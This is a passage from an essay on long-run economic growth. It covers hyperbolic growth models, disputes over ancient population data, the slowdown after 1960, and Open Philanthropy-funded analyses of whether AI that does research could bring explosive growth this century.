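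But a factor of 8 sits badly with a B of 0.55. In a simplified version of the model, Roodman derived

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

where φ is the power of existing technology in the return on research spending. A B of 0.55 gives a φ of about 0.2, so research would be getting slightly easier. The American figures give a φ of −3, which corresponds to a B of only about 0.15. An economy growing by 3.5 per cent a year with that exponent would need about 190 years to reach infinity, instead of about 50. Even someone who accepts the whole model could therefore expect a much slower acceleration than the historical fit implies.

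### When explosion turns into collapse

In the last version of the model, Roodman added natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and economic activity depletes. Resources start out plentiful, and their slow growth brings the takeoff forward by a thousand years. The explosively growing economy then uses them faster than sunlight can renew them. Output collapses as they run down, because every kind of production needs some resources.

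Roodman hoped that this outcome was unrealistic, since the model assumes that each unit of output always does the same damage, whereas people can switch to cleaner energy or clean up their water. But the model shows that an economy's growth can accelerate for thousands of years without output becoming infinite. He took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could move sharply up or down. He also noted that inventions take time to spread, which rules out a literal infinity but still allows output to become enormous.

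### How much anyone knows about early populations

Roodman mainly compared his model with constant exponential growth, which the record plainly rules out. Garfinkel compared the hyperbola with a more serious alternative, in which growth was slow and irregular until something changed around the Industrial Revolution. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether growth was already accelerating before about 1500, and the evidence for that period is poor.

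As far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas Kremer used, were open about the guesswork in their early figures and wrote that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

Agreement among other published estimates is limited evidence of their accuracy, because their authors had copied and adjusted one another's work. Roodman noted that the estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent where they overlap. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

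Errors in population estimates for still earlier times can go uncorrected for decades. Hanson preferred two early figures to Deevey's. One of them, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, was half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman multiplied the land area and population density in that paper and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained an error.

The population figure for the year 1 is a guess, and Christiano observed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in it would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration. The table shows the calculation, using Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500. Growth rates are in per cent a year.

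| Population in the year 1 | Growth, 10,000 BC to 1 | Growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 255 million | 0.042 | 0.034 |

With the highest figure, growth slows instead of speeding up. All three figures are well within HYDE's margin of error, so these data cannot show whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500. Christiano provisionally accepted this and thought the true error might well be a factor of two or more.

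### The regression to 1700

Garfinkel also asked what the figures would show if they were accurate. He fitted the hyperbolic equation, with b as the growth exponent, to population data starting in 10,000 BC, and then added later dates one by one. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This interval includes 0, so the data are consistent with simple exponential growth, and it excludes Kremer's value of 1. The estimate of b was reliably above 0 only when the series reached about 1750.

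The interval is too wide to provide much evidence for or against hyperbolic growth. If b were 0.5, each doubling would have taken about 71 per cent as long as the one before, a strong acceleration, while at −0.2 growth would have been slowing.

The result also depends on how much weight each growth figure gets. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, b was reliably above 0 for most of the end dates he tried, though still below 1. Most of this effect came from one growth figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, which covers the beginnings of farming. Without it, b was again not reliably above 0 until around the Industrial Revolution.

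Adding modern data does not solve the problem. Garfinkel gave the example of a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2 per cent a year. The regression gives a b well above 0, although the growth rate changed only once. He concluded that Kremer's main regression confirmed only that the growth rate had risen, which was already well known.

Roodman thought this was too harsh. Any curve will fit any record if the errors can take any form, so a proper test has to check whether the errors look random. If a curve predicts almost no growth after 1950 but population keeps rising, every error after 1950 has the same sign, which shows that the curve is wrong. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns, but Garfinkel did not check the errors in his counterexample. Roodman is right about method, but his own test by dates also found clusters of errors, in the nineteenth century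 and again since 1990, which count against an uninterrupted hyperbola.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong claim. Garfinkel defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to size, or a B of exactly 1. But a B of 0.55 still sends output to infinity in finite time, so the important question is whether B is above 0. Rejecting a B of 1 shows only that Kremer's value was too high.

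Garfinkel accepted this. He had started with a B of 1 and only partly rewritten the document, and he agreed that the mixture could mislead readers. He also admitted that he had never said what would count as confirmation. He now proposed that the estimated exponent should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic treatment of chance. Nobody can apply this standard until the population figures improve.

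### Genes and radiocarbon

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in two newer kinds of data. One was estimates of past "effective" population sizes, which geneticists make from the DNA of living people. A commenter explained that effective population size measures genetic diversity more than the number of people. If a farming tribe wiped out its neighbours and then multiplied, the total population could rise while the effective population fell. Garfinkel agreed that the genetic data probably provide little evidence about total population growth.

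The other source is radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists count the dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period in a region, and correct for older remains being more likely to have disappeared. More remains should mean more people. Most of the graphs Garfinkel looked at show a short, steep rise, often followed by a long stretch with little growth or even decline. Archaeologists often link the rise to the start of intensive farming. During the millennia that contain these rises, population grew at about the rate usually estimated for the years 1 to 1500.

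If that is right, fast growth was not new in the first millennium AD, and the case for a steady acceleration is weaker. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

Christiano was less convinced. One can fit two exponentials to each graph, but the break comes at a different time in each region and doesn't match any one invention or change of climate. He had fitted various random growth models and found that individual runs often look like this even when the underlying process is continuous. He also doubted that radiocarbon counts can track population while people are changing how they live, since farmers leave different remains from hunters. He thought only the Chinese series was good enough to count as evidence by itself, and he expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a set of exponentials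 would, though neither of them ran that comparison.

Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question. He had read them off published graphs without analysing them statistically, and he expected a more rigorous study by Alex Lintz, then under way, to replace most of what he had written about them. He also wasn't sure whether "intensive farming" had an independent definition or just meant whatever farming came right before a spike.

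### One transition or a long acceleration

The figures could not settle the matter, so the debate turned to evidence of how growth happened. Garfinkel leaned towards a "phase transition", in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began around the Industrial Revolution. He said that most prominent economic historians, including Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, share this view. In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. This made it worthwhile to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal, and their success led to further research that kept growth going.

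Garfinkel's other reasons concern the causes and limits of growth, which may have changed over time. Almost all energy once came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of land limited the energy each person could use until coal removed that limit. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops and newly cleared land, and relatively little from better machines. If growth had different causes in different periods, a single equation based on the number of inventors leaves out a great deal. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

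A hyperbola also doesn't easily explain where the Industrial Revolution happened. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain, yet most of the important inventions came from Britain. A commenter added that if growth had followed a hyperbola all along, historians would have little to explain.

Roodman's random shocks are a partial answer. By Garfinkel's account, about a quarter of the simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BC take off before AD 1. A model with this much randomness can't predict which country will industrialise first, or even in which millennium. Christiano thought that China would probably have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries of Europe's, and that such a gap is noise over ten thousand years. Garfinkel answered with estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half and its income per person by a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Christiano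 accepted that China was not close to industrialising, but still expected rapid innovation there within the following 500 or 1,000 years.

With that much noise, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. A noisy hyperbola contains bursts and long pauses, and a transition spread over several centuries looks gradual. Garfinkel accepted that a sufficiently noisy hyperbola does not make an industrial revolution around 1800 inevitable. The historical narratives are therefore stronger evidence against Kremer's explanation than against the shape of the curve.

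Christiano also objected that Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial societies was too long to explain a sudden change. The list included energy, transport, schooling, law, finance, attitudes to progress and organised research. If seven things drive growth and each changes in its own time, Christiano argued, overall growth should change smoothly. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and that historians often describe one as setting off another. Christiano found a break more believable for the shift to farming, when the food people grew could suddenly outweigh the food they found.

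The economic historian Anton Howes only partly agreed with each side. He argued that each improvement, such as the tractor or a cut in tariffs, gives large gains at first and then runs out. Growth looks exponential when improvements come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. The size of an industry also limits how much an improvement in it can raise total output, so a major advance in manufacturing in 1300, when most people farmed, would barely have raised the total.

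### Parameters and doublings

Christiano's main argument for the hyperbola was that it explains as much with fewer assumptions. A series of three exponentials needs a growth rate for each period and a date for each change. That is about twice as many adjustable numbers as the hyperbola has, so the series should fit much better, and he didn't think it did. The exponentials fit especially badly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another.

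He added that people take the three exponentials seriously only because of a traditional belief that farming and industry were separate revolutions. That belief comes from the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel rejected in the population figures.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years need not look like the sum of two exponentials. The period after 1500 also began unusually, as potatoes, maize and other American crops reached the Old World and allowed populations to surge. He also doubted that simplicity was a good reason to favor a hyperbola. It is the simplest curve that fits almost anything whose growth has recently sped up, and he thought extending it usually gives bad forecasts because most such cases turn out to be one-off changes.

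The two men also disagreed about how much of the evidence lies in the distant past. Christiano counted history in doublings, as he had in 2017. In Roodman's series, world product doubled about 7.2 times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and about 8.3 times between 1500 and 2019, so the later period contains more than half of the doublings in only 4 per cent of the time. Christiano treated the period between 10,000 BC and 1500 as about a third of the evidence, with the periods before and after it making up the rest, so losing the evidence of acceleration within it did not change his mind much.

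Garfinkel thought the choice of data depended on the purpose. Someone extending a trend should use all the data, but testing Kremer's explanation requires data from before the Industrial Revolution, because every theory accounts for the rise afterwards. This seems the fairest way to divide the question. The early data do not support Kremer's explanation, but the acceleration from 1500 to about 1950 is real on either account.

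Garfinkel said that his regressions had little influence on his views. He leaned towards a phase transition, but claimed only that it was at least comparable in plausibility to a noisy hyperbola, not necessarily much more plausible. He kept his main conclusion that nobody knows enough about growth before 1500 to say that it was hyperbolic.

### If growth came in jumps

Rejecting the hyperbola doesn't make another acceleration unlikely. In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that even if better data ruled the curve out, the period since the Industrial Revolution would still be far shorter than the ones before it, with far faster growth. If new modes of growth have appeared before, another might appear. His case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker. The theoretical argument that machines able to do research could restart the feedback between output and ideas would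 be unaffected.

Garfinkel largely agreed. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, a simple forecast from past cases should give better than even odds of at least one more jump, though lower odds than a hyperbola implies. Roodman was open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all over. But he pointed out that even a small probability that the hyperbola is right greatly raises the chance of extreme outcomes, because its forecasts have no upper limit.

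The odds of "at least one more jump" give no date for it, and estimates of the timing depend more on whether we count in years or in doublings than on the shape of the curve. Two jumps in twelve thousand years is one every six thousand, which gives a chance of under 2 per cent in any one century. Two jumps in about 15.5 doublings of world product is one every 7.7 doublings. At growth of 3.5 per cent a year, a century contains about five doublings, so the chance is nearly one half. Both chances are somewhat too high because the count begins at the start of the first jump. The calculation by doublings also assumes that each doubling is equally likely to bring a jump, whether it comes from population growth, as most did before 1800, or from higher income per person.

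## Whether the end of hyperbolic growth after 1960 undermines the forecasts

A sceptic can accept that growth accelerated for centuries and still reject the forecasts. The sceptic argues that they extrapolate a hyperbolic trend that ended around 1960, sees no sign since then that the trend is returning, and concludes that the forecasts have lost their support.

The end of hyperbolic growth damages some forecasts much more than others. Von Foerster's date for infinite population and Roodman's median date of 2047 for infinite output both come from extending a hyperbola, and Christiano's 2017 sequence of ever shorter doublings comes close to doing so. Hanson's growth modes follow a different curve, but growth speeds up after 2000 on that curve too. The models in which machines replace workers don't need ancient data, and neither does Christiano's argument that weaker AI will come before stronger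 AI. For these, the reason the acceleration stopped matters more than the fact that it stopped.

### When the acceleration stopped

The year 1960 comes from the population figures. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) shows the growth rate switching sharply from rising to falling at about 3 billion people, between 1960 and 1970. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the slowdown from about 1963, and some estimates put the peak growth rate as late as 1968. World product kept accelerating a little longer, since the fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years and ended in 1975. Output per person in the leading countries stopped accelerating much earlier.

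| Series | Fastest growth | Rate then | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 1960s | about 2 per cent a year | about 1 per cent |
| World product | 1960 to 1975 | 4.7 per cent | about 3.5 per cent |
| Frontier output per person | no lasting rise since about 1900 | about 2 per cent | about 2 per cent, perhaps less |

Frontier incomes stopped accelerating around 1900, so nothing that happened in the 1960s can explain why they did. World product kept accelerating for about sixty more years because population grew faster and countries such as Japan were catching up, but neither could go on indefinitely. Davidson finds the same gap when he compares long-run growth models with the data. The models overpredict growth in frontier incomes from about 1900, but overpredict growth in world product only from about 1960.

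Slower population growth also accounts for most of the fall in output growth between the peak and today. At the peak, output grew by 4.7 per cent a year and population by 2 per cent, so output per person grew by about 2.7 per cent. Recently, output has grown by 3.5 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, so output per person has grown by 2.5 per cent. Population explains less of the slowdown from 1975 to 1995, when it was still growing fast but growth in output per person fell to about 1.7 per cent.

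Better measurement would probably not restore the acceleration. De Long's fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods, spread evenly over two centuries, adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth both before and after 1975. Only a large rise in unmeasured benefits since 1975 would change this conclusion, and the benefit Nordhaus estimated for personal internet use was far too small to do so.

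### How far the curves missed

A hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, projected forward from the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, reaches infinite output in 2007. The table compares that curve, and the one from Hanson's three-mode model, with Christiano's list.

| Doubling after 1975 | Hyperbola | Hanson's three modes | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
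| Second | 7 years | 14 years | more than 20 years |
| Third | 5 years | 13 years | unfinished |

Extending the trend from earlier dates also produces wrong forecasts. AI Impacts extended the long-run trend from a range of dates, and the curves that started between 1300 and 1950 reached infinity in the later part of the twentieth century.

Hanson's miss is in some ways more informative, because he made his forecast in 2000, when the slowdown had already lasted 25 years. He noted that Kremer and others had corrected their population models for it. He preferred to measure growth by world product, partly because wealth was by then rising faster than people were able or willing to have children. But in his fitted curve, growth rises from 5.1 per cent a year in 2000 to 5.7 per cent in 2020, and continues toward 11.6 per cent, which would double output every 6.3 years.

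In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) answered Hal Finney, a reader who had at first taken 2019, the date at which industry would overtake the "old" economy, for a typing error. On the fitted curve, world product in 2019 should have been 2.7 times its 2000 level, but in Roodman's series it had only doubled. Hanson's four-exponential model, in which industry doubles every 15 years, came closer, at about 2.4 times the 2000 level.

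The recent shortfall in growth may not be a passing fluctuation like the earlier swings that Hanson's models also missed. Those swings lasted 500 to 1,500 years, but a farming economy doubled fewer than two times in 1,500 years. The world economy has doubled about two and a half times since 1975, so measured in doublings, the recent shortfall has already lasted longer than those swings did.

The miss also weakens Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode. He got a doubling time in weeks by dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the size of past jumps. If industry really doubles every 20 years, it grows only about 45 times as fast as farming did, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. His claim that a new mode will arrive "within a century or so", which he repeated on Overcoming Bias, can't be proven wrong for many decades. His model's prediction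 that growth would approach a 6.3-year doubling time can be checked sooner, and so far it has been wrong.

### Fewer children

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay, which grew out of a conversation with Christiano, offered one explanation for the slowdown in both population and economic growth. The feedback between people and ideas ended when people began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, so the number of inventors no longer rose with output.

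Machines made up for only part of this, because a tractor can replace a team of farmhands but can't invent a better tractor. Alexander thought AI might let people turn money into researchers again, this time by buying more computers. On his account, the AI would not have to be much more intelligent than a person, as long as its numbers grew with the money available.

Alexander distinguished the choice to have smaller families from an earlier change, when technology began to advance faster than the population could grow and incomes started to rise, as in Kremer's fuller model. He credited this idea to Christiano. He dated the earlier change in England to around 1650 and the fall in family size to about two centuries later. His graphs show Britain roughly following a hyperbola between those dates, and the world following one until about 1960. He labelled the whole essay very speculative.

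One of the graphs plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic axes. Counting back from 2020 spreads out the latest decades and makes the break look more dramatic. A reader who replaced 2020 with 2050 or 2100 found that a straight line came close to most of the recent points. But growth still fell well behind the trend when AI Impacts plotted doubling times against the size of the economy, which requires no end date.

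The timing is a more serious problem. A child born in 1968 would have started a research career around 1990, so the fall in birth rates after the 1960s can't have reduced the number of inventors by 1975. The earlier fall in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, from about 1880, fits better, because growth in frontier incomes levelled off a couple of decades later.

American growth is a potential problem even for that version. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed steady. If the stock of ideas had simply grown in step with the US population, income growth should have slowed too. But Americans also use ideas from abroad, so the US population is a poor measure of how many people produce the ideas they use.

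### More researchers for the same growth

A better answer comes from counting researchers instead of people. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed what economists call a semi-endogenous model of growth. Research produces technology inside the model, but in the long run growth depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Its research equation resembles the one in the general version of Kremer's model, with research effort, X, in place of population:

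growth rate of A = X × A^(φ−1)

Here A is technology, and φ again measures how much existing knowledge helps in making more. If φ is below 1, technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows at 1 − φ times that rate.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used about eighty years of American data to estimate how quickly ideas had been getting harder to find. Davidson gives their estimate of φ as −2.1, a little milder than the −3 that Roodman derived from the same work. On Davidson's figure, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology. If capital's share of income is one third, technology has to improve by about 1.3 per cent a year for output per person to grow by 2 per cent, with capital accumulation supplying the rest. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 4 per cent a year, doubling every 17 years, to keep incomes rising at their usual pace.

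This fits the twentieth century well, because the number of researchers grew exponentially while frontier incomes kept growing at about the same rate. It also helps with Roodman's puzzle, because research can expand quickly in a country whose population is growing slowly, as long as a rising share of its people do research.

That share can't rise for ever. If research effort eventually grows only as fast as a population growing by 1 per cent a year, technology would improve by about 0.3 per cent a year and output per person would grow by about 0.5 per cent. If population stopped growing, income growth would gradually fall towards zero. Davidson thinks it about 75 per cent likely that population growth is the ultimate source of the recent exponential growth, so without advanced AI he leans towards slower growth this century. Anyone who accepts this explanation of why growth stopped accelerating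 has reason to doubt that it will stay at 2 per cent.

Machines that can do research would remove this dependence on population, because X could then grow with output.

### Explanations that AI would not remove

Davidson decided that smaller families were probably the main reason growth stopped accelerating. He also considered whether the cause was that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case AI researchers would face the same harder problems. He found that in several models growth would have continued to accelerate if population had kept responding to output, even with returns to research as poor as Bloom and colleagues measured. Without that response, the acceleration would have ended even if returns had been much better.

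The claim that hyperbolic growth would have ended anyway is well supported. In the equation above, with a fixed number of human researchers, technology's growth rate rises only if φ is above 1, which would mean that each percentage gain makes the next one easier.

The claim that hyperbolic growth would otherwise have continued depends on how much land matters in production. In the general version of Kremer's model, with research proportional to population, a φ of −2.1 and a land share of one third give a growth exponent, B, of −0.03. Population would then grow roughly exponentially, without accelerating, even though every improvement in technology still fed more people. With the same φ and a land share of one tenth, B is 0.69 and growth would be strongly hyperbolic.

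Land is a minor input in a modern economy, so Davidson's claim is reasonable for the twentieth century. But if growth accelerated in farming economies, where land was a major input, ideas must have been easier to find then than Bloom's figures imply. In that case φ has fallen over time, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas may partly explain the slowdown. Davidson concedes that people can reasonably be unsure what ended the acceleration, and adds that research might become easier again.

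Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that inventions such as electric light and running water transformed life in a way that later ones could not repeat. In *Fully Grown*, Dietrich Vollrath attributed much of the American slowdown to an ageing population and a shift of spending towards services, both of which he saw as results of prosperity. AI might still bring large new gains, but on these accounts it would not be repairing a broken feedback loop.

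Pietro Peretto's 2020 model gives another reason for steady growth. In the model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but profits attract new firms that spread the research effort more thinly. Better research tools might then attract more firms without speeding up growth. Davidson finds it hard to believe two of the model's implications: that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, although many industries have become more concentrated, and that a law against starting new firms would send output to infinity. Still, the model raises the possibility that some market pressure holds growth steady.

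The sharpness of the turn in the 1960s suggests a different kind of explanation. According to *Models of the World human population growth*, the age structure of the population, literacy, the share of people living in cities and several financial indices also changed unusually fast in that decade. The paper compares this to a phase transition, such as water freezing, in which a system changes state once some quantity passes a threshold. The comparison doesn't imply that AI would reverse the change. But a phase transition in the 1960s can't be the whole explanation, because frontier incomes had stopped accelerating long before the world's population reached 3 billion.

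If Garfinkel is right that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, there was no long-running acceleration for AI to restart. AI could still cause another jump in growth, but people would have to base that argument on what AI can do.

### Counting the slowdown in years and in doublings

Christiano argued that time in economic history is better measured in doublings of output than in years. To be consistent, he has to measure the period since 1960 that way too. World product has doubled about three and a half times since 1960, out of roughly sixteen doublings since 10,000 BC, so the slowdown and the peak just before it take up more than a fifth of the record. Measured in years, the same period is only about half of 1 per cent of the record, which makes it easier to dismiss as a pause like the centuries of plague and stagnation that earlier growth survived.

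A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* used this method to argue against him. In 1965 the world economy was growing by about 6 per cent a year. By 2017 it had doubled three more times and was growing by about 3.5 per cent. The reader claimed that, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth before, so the highest growth rates might already be in the past.

The comparison of growth rates starts from an unusually good year. The end of hyperbolic growth is also less unusual than it sounds on Hanson's reading of history, in which the farming economy doubled 7.6 times at a roughly steady pace before industry arrived. But a lasting fall in the growth rate is harder to explain than a long period of steady growth, so the objection is a good one.

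How much these doublings count against a forecast depends on the kind of growth it assumes. If growth followed a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of about 2.6 over the two and a half doublings since 1975, to about 12 per cent a year. Actual growth of 3 to 3.5 per cent rules out that curve as a description of the present economy. If growth instead comes in rare jumps, with two in the last fifteen or so doublings, the chance of no jump in another two and a half is about 70 per cent, so the period since 1975 is hardly any evidence that jumps are over.

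Christiano's view, given in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, lies somewhere between these. He thought acceleration happens rather randomly, with a significant chance of it during each doubling, and he accepted that decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely. If the chance is one third per doubling, two and a half doublings would pass without acceleration about 36 per cent of the time. Someone who had been 80 per cent sure that this pattern still held, and 20 per cent sure that acceleration had ended for good, should now be about 59 per cent sure of the pattern, which still leaves further acceleration more likely than not.

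The same reader also cited long-range projections, including a review by the OECD, in which growth keeps slowing until 2050. These are weaker evidence than they seem. Davidson examined a number of papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assume a constant rate of technological progress and take the size of the workforce as given, often from United Nations population projections. Projections built this way could not show an acceleration caused by machines that do research, however likely it is.

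### Whether anyone predicted the slowdown

Supporters of the population explanation can argue that their theory implies the end of hyperbolic growth, since growth should stop accelerating once more output no longer leads to more people. This argument would be more convincing if somebody had made the prediction in advance. Birth rates in several rich countries had been falling since about 1880, apart from the baby boom after the Second World War. Von Foerster and his colleagues could have allowed for this decline in their 1960 equation, but they didn't.

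Later models do allow for it. Population growth slows as technology advances in Ronald Lee's 1988 model, and once people are rich enough in Kremer's 1993 model. People have fewer children as technological progress speeds up in Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, and as incomes rise in Jones's 2001 model. All of these economists knew that population growth had already begun to slow. Jones likewise designed his 1995 model to explain why growing numbers of researchers had not produced faster economic growth.

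So economists fitted the explanation afterwards. It is still better than adding a term to the hyperbola to bend it downwards after 1960, because birth rates are measured separately from growth, and they show the link between output and population breaking. The semi-endogenous model also implied that growth would eventually slow further, and frontier growth does seem to have slowed over the last two decades or so. But Gordon's account also gives reason to expect this slowdown, so it doesn't favour either account.

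The claim that matters most for AI, that growth would accelerate again if the supply of researchers rose automatically with output, is still untested because no large economy has had that link since the nineteenth century. AI could eventually provide the test. On the semi-endogenous account, technology should improve noticeably faster if machines came to do much of the world's research and total research effort grew much faster than 4 per cent a year. If it didn't, a shortage of researchers was probably not what had been holding growth back. The account could also fail without AI, if the research workforce stopped growing and frontier incomes still rose by 2 per cent a year for decades.

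Data on world product will take longer to settle the question. World product would have to grow by more than 4.7 per cent a year for well over a decade to double faster than it did in the doubling that ended in 1975. In the earliest version of Christiano's sequence, output doubles between 2025 and 2035, which requires average growth of 7.2 per cent a year. If the IMF's October 2026 forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, growth would have to average about 8 per cent over the remaining eight years. Missing that date would not refute Christiano, since he had little idea when the sequence would begin, but another full doubling at the present pace would be further evidence against him.

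## The case for explosive growth in the 2020 and 2021 reports

If smaller families ended the long acceleration in growth, machines that can do research might restart it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how seriously to take that possibility because it was deciding how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI relative to other causes.

In a 2020 draft report, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. She put the chance of such AI at about 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100.

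Under that definition, anyone certain that world product would keep growing by 3 per cent a year until 2100 also had to be certain that transformative AI would not arrive by then. If economists had good reasons to be certain of steady growth, Cotra's probabilities were far too high. Her definition leaves out the danger Kokotajlo described, in which people lose control of AI before economic growth accelerates, so a low chance of explosive growth would not have been reassuring by itself.

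The funder's research consisted of Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks and a report by Davidson, published in June 2021. At Karnofsky's prompting, Davidson asked how likely it was that world product would grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100, and whether economics gave any strong reason to dismiss Cotra's estimates.

### Three arguments and the data they need

Davidson's first argument starts from models such as Kremer's, in which more ideas lead to more output, then to more people, and so to more ideas. If AI systems could take the place of the extra people, the same loop should speed up growth again. He also found that models economists had designed for the steady growth of the twentieth century typically produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour in them, as in the derivation with machine workers. His last argument, which does not depend on a growth model, is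 that growth rose a great deal in the past for reasons economists still dispute, so 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

If every estimate of world product before 1500 were worthless, the argument from ideas would lose much of its support, because a single slow transition of the kind Garfinkel proposed would explain the rest of the record just as well. Davidson concedes that the data allow this explanation, but he still thinks the feedback loop probably mattered, partly because of Kremer's comparison of isolated regions.

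Davidson also refitted Roodman's equation to shorter series. The equation still predicted eventual explosive growth when the data began in 1800. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above one half when the series began in 1300 or earlier, but not when it began in 1600. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on ancient data, but the equation could still be wrong because, as Garfinkel had objected, a single past rise in growth is enough to produce such a forecast.

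The argument from capital replacing labour never used the early figures, so it would be no weaker without them. Its weak point is that no economy has yet had machines that can replace workers generally, so twentieth-century data can't test the models under that condition.

The argument from ignorance depends only on growth having once been much slower, which economists can show without ancient statistics. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's work, cited a 1997 paper by Lant Pritchett, which starts from the fact that people cannot survive below a certain income. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2 per cent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years, so incomes can't have been growing at that pace for much longer. But the argument doesn't support any particular growth rate or date, and it doesn't rule out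 a lasting slowdown either.

### Starting from today's growth rate

Roodman's equation predicts that growth should already be much faster than it is, so Davidson built a cruder model that starts from the actual rate. He divided history into periods in which world product grew 1.6-fold, worked out the growth rate in each, and divided each rate by that of the previous period. To project the next period, the model multiplies the current growth rate by one of these ratios, chosen at random. Recent ratios are more likely to be chosen, and one from 1820 has about half the weight of one from 2000.

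Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40 per cent with each doubling of world product. If it rose by that much at every doubling, it would go from 3.5 per cent to more than 30 per cent in seven doublings, which would take about 65 years. When the increases are instead drawn at random with Davidson's preferred weights, the median date for explosive growth is 2093, 50 years later than the 2043 he got from Roodman's equation. The same calculation gives a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15 per cent chance that it never happens.

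Davidson did not take these figures literally. The model uses no information about AI or birth rates, and its dates depend on his decision to measure changes in growth as ratios. He notes that if he had measured them as differences, so that growth might gain one or two percentage points at a time, the model would have predicted explosive growth much later.

### The evidence for ordinary growth

Incomes in the leading countries have grown steadily, which counts against the case for explosive growth. Davidson thought this was a bigger problem for the long-run models than the slowdown in world product growth since 1970. World product grew 5.4-fold during that slowdown, while output in the leading countries grew roughly 10- to 15-fold over about 120 years without accelerating. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every figure after 1870 fell below the model's median prediction.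 The leading countries were also spending a rising share of their income on research, which should have helped growth accelerate.

The sceptical side in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, added that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers had each transformed material life, yet none is easy to find on a chart of American growth. So even a technology as important as electricity may not change the growth rate. Davidson's case depends on AI replacing human labour across nearly the whole economy, which those technologies did not do.

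He also had to explain why economists did not expect explosive growth. In a 2018 survey by Christensen, experts forecast on average that output per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All of them put the chance of average growth above 6 per cent at less than 10 per cent. On a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, growth of 30 per cent would be practically impossible, at about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

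That comparison understates the chance of explosive growth because the experts were forecasting an average over many decades. If output per person grows by 2 per cent a year for seventy years and by 30 per cent a year for ten, the average over the eighty years is only about 5.1 per cent. On the same bell curve, an average that high has about a 1 in 300 chance, which is very small but no longer absurd.

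Davidson had other reasons not to defer to the survey. The organisers had shown the experts growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and had not mentioned advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow when a question is very uncertain. Davidson still found the survey the most compelling evidence for ordinary growth, and listed the experts' reasons for ruling out explosive growth as something to investigate.

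### Why slower growth was his main alternative

Davidson did not assume that growth would hold steady at 2 per cent if AI disappointed, because many growth models produce steady growth only when some parameter has exactly the right value. In the research equation used by Charles Jones, for example, a constant number of researchers produces steady progress only if φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is exactly 1. At 1.1 progress accelerates without limit, and at 0.9 it gradually fades. Economists call such a condition a knife-edge, and there is rarely a good reason to expect it to hold.

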